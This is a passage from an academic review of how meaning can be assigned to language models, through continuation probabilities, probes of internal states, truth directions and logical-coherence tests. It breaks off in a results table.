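Bradley and colleagues assume that the probabilities π(y | x) exist. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*, construct them by multiplying a model's next-token probabilities. Their construction accounts for the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text and for the maximum length at which generation stops. They prove that, for an unfinished prompt x, the values π(y | x) add up to 1 over the texts y at which generation can stop. The values don't add up to 1 over all texts, since π(x | x) is already 1.

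A model adds tokens only on the right, so in this construction y extends x only if y begins with x. This makes the operations less useful. No text can begin with both "John has a cat" and "Mary has a dog", so the product of their meanings is 0 everywhere. Bradley and Vigneaux leave the logical operations aside and study the geometry of the category. They define the distance from x to y as −ln π(y | x), which makes likely extensions close and texts that don't extend x infinitely far away. They then calculate the *magnitude* of this space, a measure of size that generalises counting the elements of a set:

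Mag(t) = (t − 1) · Σ H_t(p_x) + number of possible outputs

The sum is over all prompts at which the model still has to choose a token. H_t is an entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities p_x, and t is a positive number that scales all the distances. A model that makes a single choice between two outputs has magnitude 2 if it always chooses the same one, and magnitude 2.5 at t = 2 if it chooses each half the time.

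Magnitude therefore summarizes a model's uncertainty, and it counts every possible prompt equally, however unlikely anyone is to write it. It doesn't help determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. The enriched category construction also works for any model that generates text token by token, including one that picks every token at random, so the existence of the category is not evidence that a model has learned anything about meaning.

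Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024), in *Directed Metric Structures Arising in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of distance. They propose that a text's meaning could be either its distances to the texts that extend it or the distances to it from the texts it contains. They prove that the spaces built from these two meanings have the same geometry if one allows infinite values of both signs. They also approximate a text's meaning by a weighted combination of its words' meanings, which they compare to the way a model's layers mix vectors. This is closer to ordinary compositionality, but each weight depends on how likely the word is to extend to the whole text, so the words' meanings alone don't determine the result.

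### Scoring sampled continuations

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned the idea into something one can measure. They compare only what comes after two sentences, which they call *trajectories*, and not the sentences themselves. Two sentences that share no words can therefore have similar meanings. To compare u and v, they do the following:

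1. Sample 20 continuations of u and 20 of v, each up to 20 tokens long.
2. Score all 40 continuations after u and again after v. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long continuation doesn't score lower just because it is long.
3. For each continuation, take the difference between the logarithms of its two scores, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences is the distance between u and v.

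For example, if there were only two continuations, one scoring 0.5 after u and 0.4 after v and the other scoring 0.2 after u and 0.3 after v, the differences between their natural log scores would be about 0.22 and 0.41. The distance would be the average of these differences, about 0.31.

They tested the method on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that a method ranks the pairs exactly as people do.

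| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probability of one sentence after the other, Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
| Trajectories, GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Best comparison model not trained to compare sentences, 11 billion parameters | 58.0 |
| Trajectories, Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| Trajectories, LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |
| SimCSE, trained to compare sentences | 76.3 |

The first row shows why the indirect comparison is useful. A sentence can be likely to follow another without meaning the same thing. The trajectory method did much better with the same model, without learning from examples of similar sentences. But people can rate two sentences as similar even when neither entails the other, so a good score on these sets doesn't show that the method captures truth conditions.

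Liu and colleagues also tried to detect the direction of entailment. If u entails v, then everything that follows from v also follows from u, so they expected the continuations of u to include those of v more fully than the reverse. On pairs in which one sentence was known to entail the other, their method identified the right direction 63.6% of the time with LLaMA-13B, against 50% for guessing. A similar test on 166 pairs of words, such as "puppy" and "dog", beat guessing by 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For this test they had to take the contexts from Wikipedia, because a model can't sample what comes before a word.

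This rule is the reverse of the one in the enriched category. With f = (0.5, 0.2) and g = (0.4, 0.3), f is more nearly included in g than g is in f. Bradley and colleagues' definition therefore makes f the better candidate for the entailing sentence, while Liu and colleagues' test favors g. Either direction can be justified, because a stronger sentence has more consequences but fewer continuations that are consistent with it. A model's continuations include both consequences and sentences that add detail. "A dog is barking" may continue with "Therefore, I can't sleep" or with a further description of the dog. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that continuations and consequences differ, but assume that consequences are common enough to decide the result. An accuracy of 63.6% suggests that this assumption often fails.

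### Finer distinctions than truth conditions

Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, a group that includes Nicholas Asher, argue that *continuation semantics* refines truth-conditional semantics. They compare two sentences:

- If we do this, 2/3 of the population will be saved.
- If we do this, 1/3 of the population will die.

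They take these to be true in the same worlds. But people are likely to follow the first by discussing how to carry out the plan, and the second by looking for alternatives. (The truth conditions match only if "2/3" means exactly two thirds and everyone who isn't saved dies.)

A refinement must also preserve the distinctions that truth conditions already make. It does so if we consider only continuations that are consistent with the text. "He has exactly one" is consistent with "John has at least one cat" but not with "John has at least two cats", while "He has exactly three" is consistent with both. If the language can describe every possible world in full, we can recover entailment from the strings, because x entails y exactly when every text consistent with x is also consistent with y.

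A language model doesn't have this restriction. It normally gives even contradictory continuations some small probability, and the probabilities don't mark where inconsistency begins. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that a model must learn the right distribution over the right strings, which includes telling consistent texts from inconsistent ones. They therefore claim that continuations could carry everything truth conditions do, not that a given model's continuations do.

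The researchers found that models of the time did not meet the condition. In one story, a kitten named Cotton lives in a barn, and the text adds that she wasn't alone there. The model XLNet correctly answered "no" when asked whether she lived alone, but it gave the same answer after the researchers removed the relevant sentence. XLNet and two similar models made this kind of mistake in about half of cases. When the researchers rewrote stories so that the original answer became false, accuracy fell by about 20%. Extra training reduced the first kind of mistake to about 6% but didn't help with the second. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, also had trouble with both changes. These results don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

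### Next-token prediction as a proof

Tarau (2026), in *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction*, proposes a different connection between continuations and logic. In *intuitionistic logic*, a proof of "A implies B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. Tarau writes "the cat sits" as the formula

(the → cat) → sits

We can infer "sits" from this formula and "the → cat" by *modus ponens*, the rule that derives B from A and "A implies B", so predicting the next word becomes one step in a proof. The brackets preserve word order, because (p → q) → r does not imply (q → p) → r. If we bracketed from the right instead, as p → (q → r), we could swap p and q without changing what the formula implies.

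Tarau imposes this logic on the text rather than deriving it from a trained model. One could encode a false or ungrammatical sentence in the same way, and there is no situation in which the word "the" is true. The formulas also lack probabilities. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026), an earlier version of the work, stores four sentences about cats and dogs, and the query "the cat" retrieves the three that contain it.

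The encoding led to a working network, the Arrow model, in which each token transforms a stored vector. Its design is closely related to multiplicative recurrent networks, which researchers had already used for language in 2011. Tarau deliberately trained it to memorise individual books and tested it with phrases taken word for word from them. The experiments show that one can build a working network from the encoding, but not that existing language models carry out such proofs. Tarau leaves a logical account of transformers, the networks behind most current language models, for future work.

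### Paraphrases, falsehoods and changes of corpus

If a text's meaning is its possible continuations, paraphrases can have different meanings. Adding a full stop to "The dog ate the bone" doesn't change its meaning in the ordinary sense, but it does change the continuations, because a capital letter is likely to come next only after the full stop. Liu and colleagues normally added missing full stops. When they didn't, LLaMA-13B's average on the similarity sets fell from 65.3 to 58.9.

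A use theorist can accept the contrast between "saved" and "die" as a real difference in meaning, and reply to the full stop example that only some continuations matter. One experiment supports this reply. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" after each sentence before sampling, the same model's average rose to 77.8. But this method uses the word "implies" to select continuations, so it can't also explain what implication is. The use theorist would have to explain our use of "implies" in the same way as our use of any other word.

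Common falsehoods raise another difficulty. Many people have written that goldfish have a three-second memory, so a model may give that sentence a high probability although it is false. The use theorist can answer that probability isn't meant to measure truth. False sentences have meanings too, and the likely continuations of this one include "That's a myth." Truth-conditional semantics also gives the sentence a meaning without determining whether it is true.

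This answer is right but incomplete, because a set of worlds specifies what to look for to find out whether the sentence is true, while a list of likely continuations does so only if we already understand the continuations. Some use theorists reply that there is little to explain about truth, because calling a sentence true is just another way of asserting it. Even if they are right, the probabilities reflect only what people tend to assert. An inferentialist who cares about correct inference, not just common inference, would also need more than these probabilities.

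The third objection is that the denotations depend on the training corpus. Suppose developers retrain a model after many towns have painted their fire engines green. ⟦red⟧(red firetruck) falls, but it would be odd to say that "red" has changed its meaning. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that adding texts preserves the geometry of the old meanings, but only if the distances between the old texts stay the same. Retraining usually changes those distances.

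The use theorist can say that meanings change with use, but that not every change in use is a change in meaning. To make this precise, she needs a way to tell which changes count, and the probabilities alone don't provide one. She could settle for degrees of similarity instead. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing related models that share a vocabulary by scoring the same continuations in each. She could then say that "red" means nearly the same in the old and new models, and measure the difference. But no sentence would have exactly the same meaning in two models that assign slightly different probabilities, so anyone who reports such a denotation has to say which model it came from.

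## Looking for denotations in a model's internal states

A model's probabilities are the last step of a long calculation. On the way to them the model computes internal states, which contain many more numbers and might distinguish situations that the probabilities blur together. But anyone who pairs a vector with a condition in the world has to show that the pairing isn't their own invention. Researchers who attempt this usually follow some or all of these steps:

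1. Choose a formal semantics, in a domain small enough that a computer can work out the denotations.
2. Compute the correct denotation for each text without consulting the model.
3. Run the model on the texts, record its internal states, and train a probe to predict the denotations from the states. Test the probe on new texts.
4. Check that the probe reads the denotation off the state and doesn't work it out for itself.
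5. Change the state so that it should stand for something else, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The paper's version has five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It has no loops, so a program is a list of commands.

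They trained a network with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. Each example lists five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns each starting grid into its result. The text never shows the intermediate grids. They trained the network only to predict the next token, but by the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new sets of grids produced all the correct results.

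Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning as the collection of its *traces*. A trace is the sequence of grids that the program goes through from a given start, according to the language's operational semantics. This denotation includes the intermediate steps, which a function from starts to results would leave out. Those steps make a good test because the model can't have copied them from its training text.

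The probes had to predict only three facts, rather than recover whole grids: which way the robot faces, how far it is from where it started, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Computer scientists call this kind of simplification *abstract interpretation*. To find the sign of −3 × −7, for example, we need to know only that both numbers are negative.

While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard recorded the internal state from which it produced each command, averaged over the layers. They then trained three probes to predict what the three facts would be after that command. One probe was linear, and the other two were small networks with one and two hidden layers. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three facts.

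For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs. At one point it produced nine `pickMarker` commands regardless of the grids. The probe scores from this period mean little because there was hardly anything to predict. The programs then became more varied, although only 10% to 25% of them were correct, and the probe scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probe scores rose with it. Over the second half, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs were closely correlated (R² = 0.90). The correlation fits the idea that the model writes better programs because it keeps track of the grid, but doesn't establish it, since many things improve together as a network trains.

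### Giving the commands new meanings

At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2% and the largest probe 82.3%. The improvement is a little suspicious, because a larger probe can do more of the computation itself. Perhaps the model's states contain only a record of the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe, trained on the correct answers, learns to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis.

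Hewitt and Liang introduced a common control in 2019 that tests how well a probe can learn random labels. It doesn't help here because random labels destroy the regularities a probe would need to run a program. A probe that fails on them might still be running programs when the labels are real.

Jin and Rinard instead kept the commands and the recorded states and changed what the commands mean. They tried two sets of new meanings:

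| Command | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | unchanged | turn right |
| `putMarker` | unchanged | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | unchanged | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north with clear space around it, and the program is `turnRight` and then `move`. The robot ends one square east, facing east, under the original meanings, and one square west, facing west, under the flipped ones. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north and then turns to face west. Jin and Rinard worked out the new traces and trained new probes to predict them from the old states. If the states are just a record of the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

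| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes scored higher on the original meanings in every comparison, which is evidence against the idea that the states contain only a neutral record. However, the largest probe still scored 80.6% on meanings that the model had never encountered, so it must have done some calculation itself.

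Each control has a weakness. A flipped trace is usually the mirror image of the original one, so a probe could find the original position in the state and reflect it. A high score on the flipped meanings is therefore compatible with either hypothesis. The adversarial meanings are harder to track regardless of the model, because four of the five commands turn the robot, up from two. This difficulty may explain part of the drop in that column.

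The prompt may also contribute to the difference, because it includes the result grids, which follow the original meanings. A record of where the robot ends up would help a probe for the original meanings more than a probe for the others. In a further test, Jin and Rinard replaced the results with empty grids and fed the model correct programs. The original meanings then beat the flipped ones by less than half a percentage point for all three probes, but still beat the adversarial ones by 7 to 12.5 points. The small advantage over the flipped meanings looks fragile, although the model had never been given such prompts, so its states may have been less orderly than usual.

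Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was recalling grids from its training text. Every program in that text had at least six commands, so the grid after one to five commands was never shown as a program's result. Even at those early steps, the largest probe got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time. But the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the first step at which recall could help. They conclude that the model partly recalls the grids and partly computes them.

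Jin and Rinard also suggest, more boldly, that the model represents what it intends to write. Their probes predicted where the robot would be one and two commands ahead, before the model had written those commands. The best probe scored 79.2% for one command ahead and 77.3% for two. Someone who knew the current facts perfectly and guessed that nothing would change would score 83.9% and 75.6%. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it doesn't know the current facts perfectly, but a lead of 1.7 points in one of two cases is weak evidence that the model represents intentions.

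The experiment weakens Bender and Koller's claim that a learner can use unit tests only if its developers equip it to interpret them. The grids work like unit tests, and Jin and Rinard's model received them as plain tokens, with no built-in means of interpreting them. But this doesn't settle whether text can teach reference, because the robot exists only in descriptions of grids, so there was nothing outside the text for the model's states to refer to.

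### Emptying a beaker

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands but didn't edit the model's states, so they didn't test whether the model uses what the probes found. Li, Nye and Andreas had already run an experiment that edited the states of two earlier models, BART and T5, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021).

The denotations come from dynamic semantics, in which an *information state* is the set of situations compatible with the text so far. A claim such as "the chest contains the apple" may be true in all of these situations, false in all of them, or true in only some, in which case it counts as unknown. After "The only thing in the chest is an old key", the claim is false, although the sentence doesn't mention an apple. A probe that recovers this has found information that the text doesn't state explicitly.

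One set of texts describes beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from a text adventure game. A linear probe on T5 recovered the complete state of 75.5% of the beakers, a modest gain over the 64.9% from a probe on an untrained network and the 62.7% from guessing that a beaker's contents never change. The results were clearer for the game, where the probe recovered the whole information state 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an untrained network.

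For the intervention, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that began with the same description of the beakers, followed by an instruction to empty beaker 1 in the first text and beaker 2 in the second. They ran the model on both texts, then took the states from the first and replaced those for the words describing beaker 2 with the corresponding states from the second. No real text produces this combination, but if the states stand for the contents of the beakers, it represents both beakers as empty. The model then generated the next instruction from the combined states, and Li and colleagues counted how often that instruction made sense with both beakers empty. An instruction to pour from either beaker, for instance, would not.

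| States the model worked from | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text (beaker 1 empty) | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text (beaker 2 empty) | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Combination (both empty) | 57.7% | 75.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe score because the edit changed what the model wrote in the predicted direction. But Li and colleagues replaced whole vectors, which may carry other information about beaker 2, such as that somebody has just drained it. A model that simply avoids recently drained beakers would give similar results. Editing only the part of the vector that the probe reads would test the claim more directly.

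*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that testing the model's predictions, instead of using a probe, gave results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. It also reports that adding explicit descriptions of the beakers to the training text improved both the model's predictions of their contents and its language modelling. A model that already tracked the beakers well would have had less room to improve.

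The experiment also wouldn't work unchanged on most current chatbots. BART and T5 first process the whole text in both directions, so the state for the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. Most chatbots compute each state only from the text up to that point, so a researcher would have to look for the beaker's final contents at a later position.

### Directions for truth

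The grids and beakers have computable denotations because somebody designed a tiny world for them. Nobody can list every situation that ordinary English distinguishes, so for general text researchers look for something smaller, the sentence's truth value. Most of them use a linear probe. If h is the model's state after it has processed a sentence, the probe computes

w · h + b

and classifies the sentence as true if the result is above zero. The vector w is called a *truth direction*, because the further a state lies along w, the more strongly the probe classifies the sentence as true.

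Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether such a probe has found something like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the probe is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts are logically consistent, survive paraphrase, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works for different subjects.
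- *Use*: the model draws on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces text.

All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think none is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) relied on accuracy. Their probes did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some negations. A probe that detects whether words usually go together would do well on the original statements, but it would also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

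Adding negations to the data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and often with "believed by most Westerners". A probe that tracked either of these other properties would pass tests on the labeled statements but go wrong on disputed questions, where people would most like to know what a model represents.

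Coherence can be checked without labels, but coherence alone can't single out the actual world. We know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. Burns and colleagues (2022) used a version of coherence to find truth directions without labelled data. But for any possible world w, including one where Paris is in Italy, exactly one of x and "not x" is true at w, and "x and y" is true at w just when x and y both are. Every possible world therefore gives a coherent set of verdicts.

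### Negation, conjunction and context

In a compositional semantics, "not" is an operation that turns ⟦x⟧, the set of worlds where x is true, into the set of all other worlds. A truth direction should show some trace of this operation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that in early and middle layers, models move a representation of "not" to the position of the word it negates, and that later layers contribute little. It also reports that summing the two representations can't explain how models handle negation.

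Adding the same vector v to every state can't negate both true and false sentences, because it changes the probe's result by w · v for every sentence. If true sentences score +1 and false ones −1, negation has to lower a true sentence's score by 2 and raise a false sentence's score by 2, so the model has to do something different depending on the sentence it is negating.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether probes trained on simple statements also work on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The researchers apply the probes to the states that Llama-3.1-8B computes for these compounds. A probe passes on a topic if its AUROC is above 0.5, meaning that it ranks a true compound above a false one more often than not. A probe could easily pass without distinguishing "and" from "or", by tracking only how many of the two statements are true. A true conjunction has two true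 parts and a false one has at most one, while a true disjunction has at least one and a false one has none, so the count ranks compounds perfectly within each type. A more telling test would compare "Paris is in France and penguins can fly" with "Paris is in France or penguins can fly", because each contains one true statement but only the second compound is true.

There is also some evidence against uniformity. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth direction seems to differ even between closely related statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One hypothesis they consider is that models represent truth separately for each kind of statement and have no general feature for it. They also found that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers, which makes sense if a model evaluates A and B before it evaluates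 "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein would still call a representation uniform if a rule determined where to look for each kind of sentence.

Even a perfect truth direction would not give us a denotation. It would show whether the actual world is in ⟦x⟧, but it could not distinguish Quine's sentences about hearts and kidneys, since both are true in the actual world. To find the denotation, a researcher has to vary the situation. They could tell a model that John has no cats, then one, two and three, follow each statement with "John has at least two cats", and see when the probe classifies that sentence as true. If it does so only for two and three, the experiment has recovered {w2, w3}.

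This works only if the probe tracks truth in the situation that the prompt describes, as Li and colleagues' probes did. Researchers usually train truth probes on facts about the actual world. If a prompt begins "In this story, Paris is in Italy", a direction for actual truth should still classify "Paris is in France" as true, while a direction for truth in the story should classify it as false. A model might well have both directions. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change when a prompt supplies new information, and deriving truth conditions from a model's states requires an answer to that question.

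In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets the more ambitious goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as the belief that it is hot outside. He calls the central challenge *thought logging*, which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A truth direction would supply only a small part of such a log, because the probe classifies sentences that the researcher chooses. Thought logging would also require identifying propositions that nobody had put to the system, and distinguishing believing them from, for example, wanting them to be true.

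### Information a model doesn't use

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses its supposed truth direction by shifting its internal states along that direction and checking whether it then called true statements false. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. It should recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but if we shift that representation towards falsity, it might recommend a newspaper instead. They point out that such tests are harder to interpret for truth than for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should predict "is" instead of "are". What a model should do with its beliefs, however, depends on its goals, since a model trying to deceive someone also needs accurate beliefs.

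*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model's internal states can contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers. The study compares probes with the models' own answers in six models whose developers published both a base version, trained to predict text, and a version with further training as an assistant. For statements with negations, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several of the base models didn't use this information in their answers, but their assistant versions did.

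The near-perfect result shows that a probe can detect from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true, even when the model answers as if that information weren't there. The result is higher than the 40% to 60% that Herrmann and Levinstein found, but it doesn't show that the older probes would now succeed, because the models, statements and probes were all different.

To find where the repair took place, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and assistant versions of a model. From the middle layers on, the states that mattered were at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models Laubrock traced. Most of the change, then, was in how the models got from the statement to an answer. Probing only the statement would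 have revealed little difference between a model that answers correctly and one that doesn't.

In the same study, Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A habit of answering "human" can't explain the reversed rankings, because it would affect all texts equally and leave their order unchanged. The further training made the answers worse on average. In another experiment, 2,000 labelled examples about news texts improved the answers for newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages, while the probes on the texts changed little.

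These results make it hard to determine what a model's output means by probing its states alone. If a state carries the information that a statement is true but the model's answer doesn't depend on that information, we can't learn what the answer means from the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has a similar consequence. On their view, a state represents something only if training selected it for carrying that information, which is unlikely if the information never affected the output.

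### Many readings of the same vectors

An intervention can show that a model uses a state, but not what the state stands for. The flipped commands illustrate this, since the largest probe recovered both the robot's path and its mirror image from the same vectors almost equally well. One can prefer the original interpretation because a simpler probe recovers it better, much as Lewis preferred natural classes to arbitrary ones. This preference rules out interpretations that need a complicated probe, but not those that only change the labels. If a linear probe distinguishes states for cats from states for cherries, another linear probe with the two labels swapped is exactly as simple. To choose between them, we need something outside the network, such as what the words in the training text referred to.

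Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that any set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. They also claim that "bat" has a single vector, and that each whole sentence likewise has one vector "irrespective of the context of use". They conclude that even if such a vector caused the model to output "bat", it couldn't determine which kind of bat the output was about.

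This is right about the *input embedding*, the vector a model starts from for each token, but the beaker experiment shows that later states depend on context. The words describing beaker 2 were the same in both texts, so if the same words always produced the same states, swapping those states would have changed nothing. Li and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Wiedemann and colleagues that found fine-grained word senses in such states.

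This doesn't yet show that the states for "bat" differ by sense. Someone could test it in the following way:

1. Write many sentences in which earlier words settle the sense, such as "The zookeeper fed the bat" and "The cricketer dropped the bat".
2. Train a probe to predict the sense from the state at "bat", and test it on sentences about other people and places.
3. Check that the probe isn't just detecting the topic, with sentences like "The cricketer was bitten by a bat".
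4. Exchange the states between sentences and see whether the model goes on to write about wings or about handles.

The earlier words matter because, as Laubrock explains, a state in these models can't depend on later words. If a text begins with "A bat is stuck in the window", the state at "bat" will be the same whether the text goes on to mention fur or a broken handle, and only the states at later words can differ. If a question about flying mammals comes before the sentence, it can change the state at "bat".

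When the model writes the sentence itself, the state at "bat" is also the wrong place to look, because the model computes that state after choosing the word. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, Sita's intention is the thought that causes her to say "bat", and the closest counterpart in a model is the state from which it predicts the word. A researcher would have to show that this state differs depending on whether the model is about to continue with the animal or the equipment, and that changing the state changes the continuation. Jin and Rinard's attempt to predict the robot's later positions is a small step in this direction, though its results, described above, were weak.

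If such an experiment succeeded, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would lose one of their reasons for denying that models have implicit intentions, namely that nothing in the model separates the two senses. But a model could separate the senses without meaning either of them. A thermostat for two rooms has different states for each room, and few people would say that it means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still require the model's state to function as a concept that the system uses in thinking about bats.

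Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an argument that doesn't depend on the vectors for "bat". Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. Putnam's swaps show that such a language is possible, at least in principle, without making any true sentence false. If the text had been the same, training would have produced the same weights, and the model would give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this case against the suggestion that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but it applies equally to probes. In a model trained on English\*, every probe would give the same score and every intervention would have the same effect as in a model trained on English.

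An externalist can accept all of this. If writers had used "bat" for something else, the model's word would have had a different history and so a different reference, just as "water" does on Twin Earth. The argument is more damaging to anyone who hopes to find reference in the network alone. Experiments on internal states can show that a model distinguishes two senses of "bat", tracks which one applies and writes accordingly, but they can't show that one of the senses is about animals unless we also consider where the word came from or what the states are for.

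## Testing a model's predictions against logical rules

Someone who proposes a semantics for a language model can test it without looking inside the model. If x entails y, then x can't be more probable than y, however likely each world is. Suppose a model gives "John has at least two cats" a probability of 0.8 and "John has at least one cat" a probability of 0.5. These can't be the model's probabilities for the sets {w2, w3} and {w1, w2, w3}. Probabilities are *coherent* if a single distribution over worlds could produce all of them.

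An incoherent result doesn't show what went wrong. The sentences may have different denotations from the ones the test assumes, or the numbers may measure something other than how likely the sentences are to be true. The second is a serious possibility because a language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next.

### From next words to a score

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, present a testing framework called ModelLog. It has four steps:

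1. Turn predictions into true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for the claim that a certain word is an acceptable continuation of a certain text. P1 might be the claim that "dog" is acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a", and P2 the claim that "mammal" is.
2. Write the rule as a formula. Dogs are mammals, so the formula is P1 → P2.
3. Give each variable a probability, using the model's predictions. Treat the variables as independent, and add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the formula.
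4. Compare the total with the chance level, which is what the total would be if every variable had a probability of 0.5.

P1 → P2 is false only when P1 is true and P2 is false. If p1 and p2 are the two probabilities, the score is therefore

1 − p1(1 − p2)

With both at 0.5, this gives a chance level of 0.75. A model passes an item if its score is above that level. Richardson and colleagues also report how far above or below it is:

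ρ = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This is 1 for a perfect score, 0 at the chance level and negative below it.

The third step has to adjust the model's probabilities. Many words could follow "A Golden Retriever is a", and their probabilities must add up to 1, so even a good word may get only 0.02. Richardson and colleagues multiply the odds of each word, p/(1 − p), by the effective number of alternatives, N, which they calculate from the entropy of the most likely words. If N is 50, a word with a probability of 0.02 has its odds raised from about 0.02 to about 1.02, which is a probability of 0.505. In general, a word's adjusted probability is above one half if its original probability was greater than 1/(N + 1), which is roughly an equal share among the N alternatives.

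### What a pass or a failure shows

If p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.5, the score for P1 → P2 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, which fails. If p1 is 0.3 and p2 is 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, which passes even though P1 is still more probable than P2.

A score below 0.75 always means the probabilities are incoherent, because when p2 is at least as large as p1, p1(1 − p2) is at most p1(1 − p1), which is never more than 0.25. But a score above 0.75 shows only that any violation is small.

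Richardson and colleagues test five kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example | Formula | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward implication | If a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | P1 → P2 | 0.75 |
| Transitivity | If a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a Golden Retriever is a mammal | (P1 and P2) → P3 | 0.875 |
| Negation consistency | A Golden Retriever is a dog, or is not a dog | exactly one of P1, P2 | 0.5 |
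| Entity exclusivity | A Golden Retriever is a mammal, or is a reptile | exactly one of P1, P2 | 0.5 |
| Spatial exclusivity | Paris is in France, or is in Germany | exactly one of P1, P2 | 0.5 |

A model passes an "exactly one" rule if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below. Coherent probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so they pass unless both are exactly 0.5. A failure on negation is therefore a sign of incoherence, as is a failure on forward implication.

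A coherent model can fail the tests for the other three rules. A model that gives "mammal" 0.3 and "reptile" 0.2 scores 0.38 on entity exclusivity, even though two incompatible statements can both be improbable. On transitivity, a model that gives each premise 0.7 and the conclusion 0.5 scores 0.755, below the chance level of 0.875. But the probability that both premises are true can be as low as 0.4, so a conclusion at 0.5 is allowed.

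Passing many separate tests doesn't establish that a model is coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about tests on pairs of statements. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of John and Mary has a cat, exactly one of Mary and Sue does, and exactly one of John and Sue does. Each claim is possible by itself, but they can't all be true, because at least two of the three people must either both have a cat or both not have one.

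### Results for twelve base models

Richardson and colleagues generated their test items from two databases, WordNet for relations between words and YAGO for facts about named things. They then used a language model to filter out bad items, which left 307 to 975 for each rule and model family. They tested twelve base models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of items that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

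| Model | Forward implication | Transitivity | Negation | Entity exclusivity | Spatial exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M | 79.7 | 81.0 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 45.2 | 40.4 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
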